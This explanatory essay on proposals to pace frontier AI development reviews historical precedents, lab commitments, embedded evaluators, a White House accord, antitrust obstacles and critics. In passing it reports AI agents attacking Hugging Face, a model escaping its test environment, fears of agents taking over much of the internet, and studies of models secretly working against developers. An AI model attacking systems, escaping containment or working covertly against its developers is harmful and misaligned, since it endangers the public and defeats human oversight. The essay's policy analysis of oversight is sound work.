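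Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review requires researchers to describe a project's risks, and how they will reduce them, before they receive money from participating grant programmes. A panel from several disciplines then discusses the plan with them and may ask for changes. Ordinary ethics boards don't do this because, under American rules, their job is to protect a study's participants, and they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying its results.

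*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it considered 41 AI proposals. Among researchers who answered a survey, 58% (confidence interval 37% to 77%) said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

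These results are encouraging for a procedure that takes few resources, but they come from people who had just received funding through the process they were assessing, and there was no comparison group. Nobody has checked whether the reviewed projects later did less harm. The review works because the funder can withhold the grant, so it can't constrain a company that pays for its own research. It also can't catch a danger that neither the researchers nor the panel imagined.

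### When a forecast becomes a target

A widely shared forecast can change what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. From 1992 the American semiconductor industry turned the trend into a detailed plan, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which became international at the end of the decade.

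A new generation of chips needs new machines, chemicals and design software from many suppliers, and none of them wants to be ready years before the rest. Committees of engineers therefore listed what each part of the industry had to achieve and by when, and marked in red the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Each supplier could then invest knowing that the others were working to the same timetable.

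Every chipmaker could also see the dates its rivals would be aiming for and had a reason to beat them. As companies did so, the committees moved the dates forward. This is what happened to one generation, chips with features of 130 nanometres:

| Edition of the roadmap | Planned year for 130-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

Over seven years, the industry brought the date forward by three years. Moore called the trend a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. The roadmap was probably not the only cause. Demand for computers was growing quickly in the 1990s, and chipmakers would have competed without a published timetable. But the roadmap helped many separate companies move fast together, as its organisers intended.

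AI labs could treat a forecast of their own progress in the same way. Pachocki has told every competitor the score at which OpenAI expects new abilities, and an investor can now ask a lab when it will reach 0.70. A perplexity score reveals much less than the chip roadmap did, since competitors can't learn from it how to improve. They might have learned that from the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, so McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is easier to take seriously.

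Forecasters can reduce the danger by publishing what a model can do without explaining how the lab built it, and by giving wide date ranges instead of a single date that companies can try to beat. The engineers' red markings suggest that an AI timetable could also list the monitoring methods that have to work before anyone trains a model past a certain score. Pachocki's proposal has this form but does not yet specify the score.

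## Attempts to turn foresight into joint restraint

Researchers who foresaw a danger have sometimes agreed to stop work before anyone was harmed. The best-known case began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread it. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, a new method made splicing genes into bacteria easy enough for many laboratories to do.

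In July 1974 Berg and ten other biologists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium.

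They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and some experiments also required weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from very dangerous germs, remained prohibited. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

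As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. It lasted only seven months and covered few experiments, so scientists gave up little by obeying it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had invented the new method and had the most to gain from continuing, had signed the letter and were among those who stopped. Most laboratories also depended on public money that a funder could withdraw.

The later guidelines were harder to uphold once researchers were competing to make a valuable product. In 1977 a group in San Francisco, racing one at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin, used a gene carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Looking back in 2008, Berg thought scientists in public institutions had to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

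Companies already dominate frontier AI, and no single funder can cut off their money. The danger is also harder to separate from the product. Biologists in 1975 did not need germs to escape, so containment removed most of the risk without stopping their research. An AI lab may want a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and that same skill makes the model dangerous.

### Stopping ten years early

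In December 2024, biologists issued a similar warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of life's molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove, and a mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise and destroy germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail.

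In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create a mirror organism without strong evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce. Adamala had been trying to build mirror cells and gave up the project.

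Restraint requires little sacrifice in this case because no company sells mirror bacteria and scientists can pursue most of the benefits without them. But the agreement has not yet been tested by a laboratory that is close to creating mirror bacteria and wants to continue.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk.

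No leading lab agreed to pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in July Musk unveiled a new AI company, xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. The signatories had not proposed a way to check what a lab was training, and they could not withhold funding or a licence from a lab that refused to pause.

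Amodei, who now wants to slow down, still thinks the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause made little sense. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have learned little from studying them during a pause. Today's models, he argues, are a "gold mine" for alignment research. This is a fair point about experiments, but six months would also have helped with building institutions. Three years later, companies were still working out what outside evaluators could see and whether competitors could lawfully discuss a slowdown.

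In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change early, when people know least about its harms. By the time they understand the harms, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. The mirror-life biologists could act early because they had a specific mechanism to worry about and little to give up.

### What the lab employees asked for

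Employees of the leading AI companies made a more limited request on 28 July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support international work on the technical and institutional "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping research. The employees wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wanted this option because companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results.

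They said that no company or country could easily slow down alone while its competitors carried on. According to outside experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), labs therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed body to verify that everyone was slowing down at once.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement. An early count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff based on LinkedIn numbers. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have been asked and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

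The signatories' reasons varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and wanted labs to coordinate to slow it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

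John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that labs might need to coordinate. He wanted them to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government. The statement did show every lab that senior people at its rivals took a slowdown seriously. But signing a request for the means to slow down does not commit anyone to using them. In the assurance game, a lab needs to know how likely its rival is to hold back, and a signature reveals little about that, since Gao and Sawyer both signed.

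### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said he had become more worried since the summer because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

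His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who would check that each lab was keeping its promises. The other steps depend on this one, because a lab has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, describes what these might include. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer trained it further. Labs might also limit the computing power they use for training, or limit their use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI's proposed limits based on perplexity would be another version of this step.

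In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei would meanwhile block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment there, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake America.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

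- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk, including models for internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
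- Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability if its safety had not improved to match.

The law would set a minimum that individual states could exceed, and a company that obeyed it could still be sued for negligence. A qualified agency would set the levels of ability in the last principle, for which Amodei gives no figures.

The effect of the waiting period depends on how much faster the new model works than the old one, which could keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model would need 180 days to develop its successor, and the old model works half as fast. During a 90-day wait, the old model does work that would take the new model 45 days. The new model then needs another 135 days to finish, for a total of 225.

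| Time needed without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 187 days (4% longer) | 210 days (17% longer) | 225 days (25% longer) |
| 60 days | 67 days (12% longer) | 90 days (50% longer) | 105 days (75% longer) |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the wait works as a speed limit. It hardly affects slow development but has a much larger effect when AI is shortening each generation. It also gives people time to study a model before that model helps build the next one.

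### What the labs have done

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay, though smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, which would lengthen development by only 4% to 12% in the example above. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

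By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and about as much access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six employees cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators start with much less access.

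OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the agreements as useful but well short of what Altman promised.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
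|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what Amodei's plan most needs from them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may interview. However, OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions limit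 its conclusions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the same controls, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

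President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the message to companies was to press ahead and police themselves.

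The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI did not cite Altman's promise, which was the stronger of its two commitments.

### When restraint breaks competition law

An agreement among AI labs to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including plain agreements to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down this way, in which case even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it. Labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would then have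 no joint limit on their pace.

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspects that companies want both regulation and an exemption to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

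Other officials think the labs already have enough freedom. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern and referred to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy covers technical warnings and may not extend to agreements about pace or release dates. Labs can probably tell each other how a model escaped from its test environment, but they take a serious risk if they agree on when to train the next one.

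Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that their leaders made an illegal agreement. They cite, among other evidence, the essay of 12 September and the other leaders' public support for it the same day, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", set no limit or date. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed to anything definite, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further discussion.

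The biologists of 1974 did not have this problem, because their laboratories were not selling anything. A law could solve it for AI companies, because companies that obey the same speed limit do not have to agree on one among themselves. But the law would have to get past a president who has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin safety work.

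### Checking that others have slowed down

Suppose a lab promises not to use its new model in capability research for 90 days. To check this, an evaluator would need records of which model ran each task, and would have to judge whether a project was really safety work. An evaluator with employee-like access could in principle do this, but an outsider who sees only a few selected models and documents could not.

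Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their labs. They might instead count the advanced chips in large data centres, which are easier to find than a new algorithm. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as they did in the years after Bio Anchors, a model that needs 90 units of computing power to train today will need only 10 in two years. An agreement that banned training runs above 50 units would block that model now but allow it then. Limits on what models can do, which Amodei prefers, avoid this problem but require much closer inspection.

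### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown among American labs can gain only about as much time as their lead over everyone else. Suppose they are six months ahead of Chinese labs and both groups are advancing equally fast. If the American labs go at half speed, they lose the lead after a year, having gained six months. Slowing down further would use up the lead sooner without gaining more time.

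According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei hopes for an extra year or two but thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Chip controls might widen the gap, and Chinese labs would also slow down to the extent that they depend on copying American models. If neither effect is large, the plan needs China's cooperation, although Amodei describes global coordination as something to attempt as far as possible.

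China has reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal, which asks it to join in a slowdown while America restricts its access to chips. Tom's Hardware quotes the state newspaper *China Daily* describing the proposal as a "club" that drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, also argues that an agreement among democracies is too narrow. It recommends a United Nations process using verification methods from arms control, which rivals have used despite trusting each other very little. The White House has at least set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

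### Who should set the pace

The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the leading competitors to manage the response. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks each part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient.

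Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because governments require it. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate. If the industry pays them as much as its own staff, they will depend on it for their income. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

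METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR criticised the company's public risk report, although one member of the assessment team had received a job offer from Anthropic.

Karpf wrote before the second essay, in which Amodei says that nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Compulsory evaluators, government audits and full liability for negligence would address much of Karpf's case. Unlike a promise, a six-week delay also requires Anthropic to give something up. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the model would have been ready for training in November, and the company can end a voluntary measure whenever it wants.

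### People who think pacing harmful

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If the forecast is right, a year's delay might lead to millions of deaths. Suppose it led to ten million. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or expects the extra year to achieve nothing, would reject the delay.

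Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep out smaller ones. Amodei would exempt smaller companies and make officials follow clear procedures before blocking a model. But the exemption would not help a small company once it reached the frontier and had to meet rules that older companies had helped design.

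### People who want a full stop

Others think a speed limit is far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so a careful company would fail as surely as a careless one. They want an international ban, with monitoring of the chips needed to train advanced AI. They think a 90-day wait only postpones the disaster unless researchers learn how to make such a system safe during it.

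A ban is also simpler to verify, because inspectors can more easily tell whether a huge data centre is running than whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. But almost every capable country would have to take part, and the ban would have to cover smaller and smaller training runs as algorithms improved.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he values its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Amodei does not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took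 part. His answer would show whether he objects to a pause itself or only doubts that anyone can arrange one.
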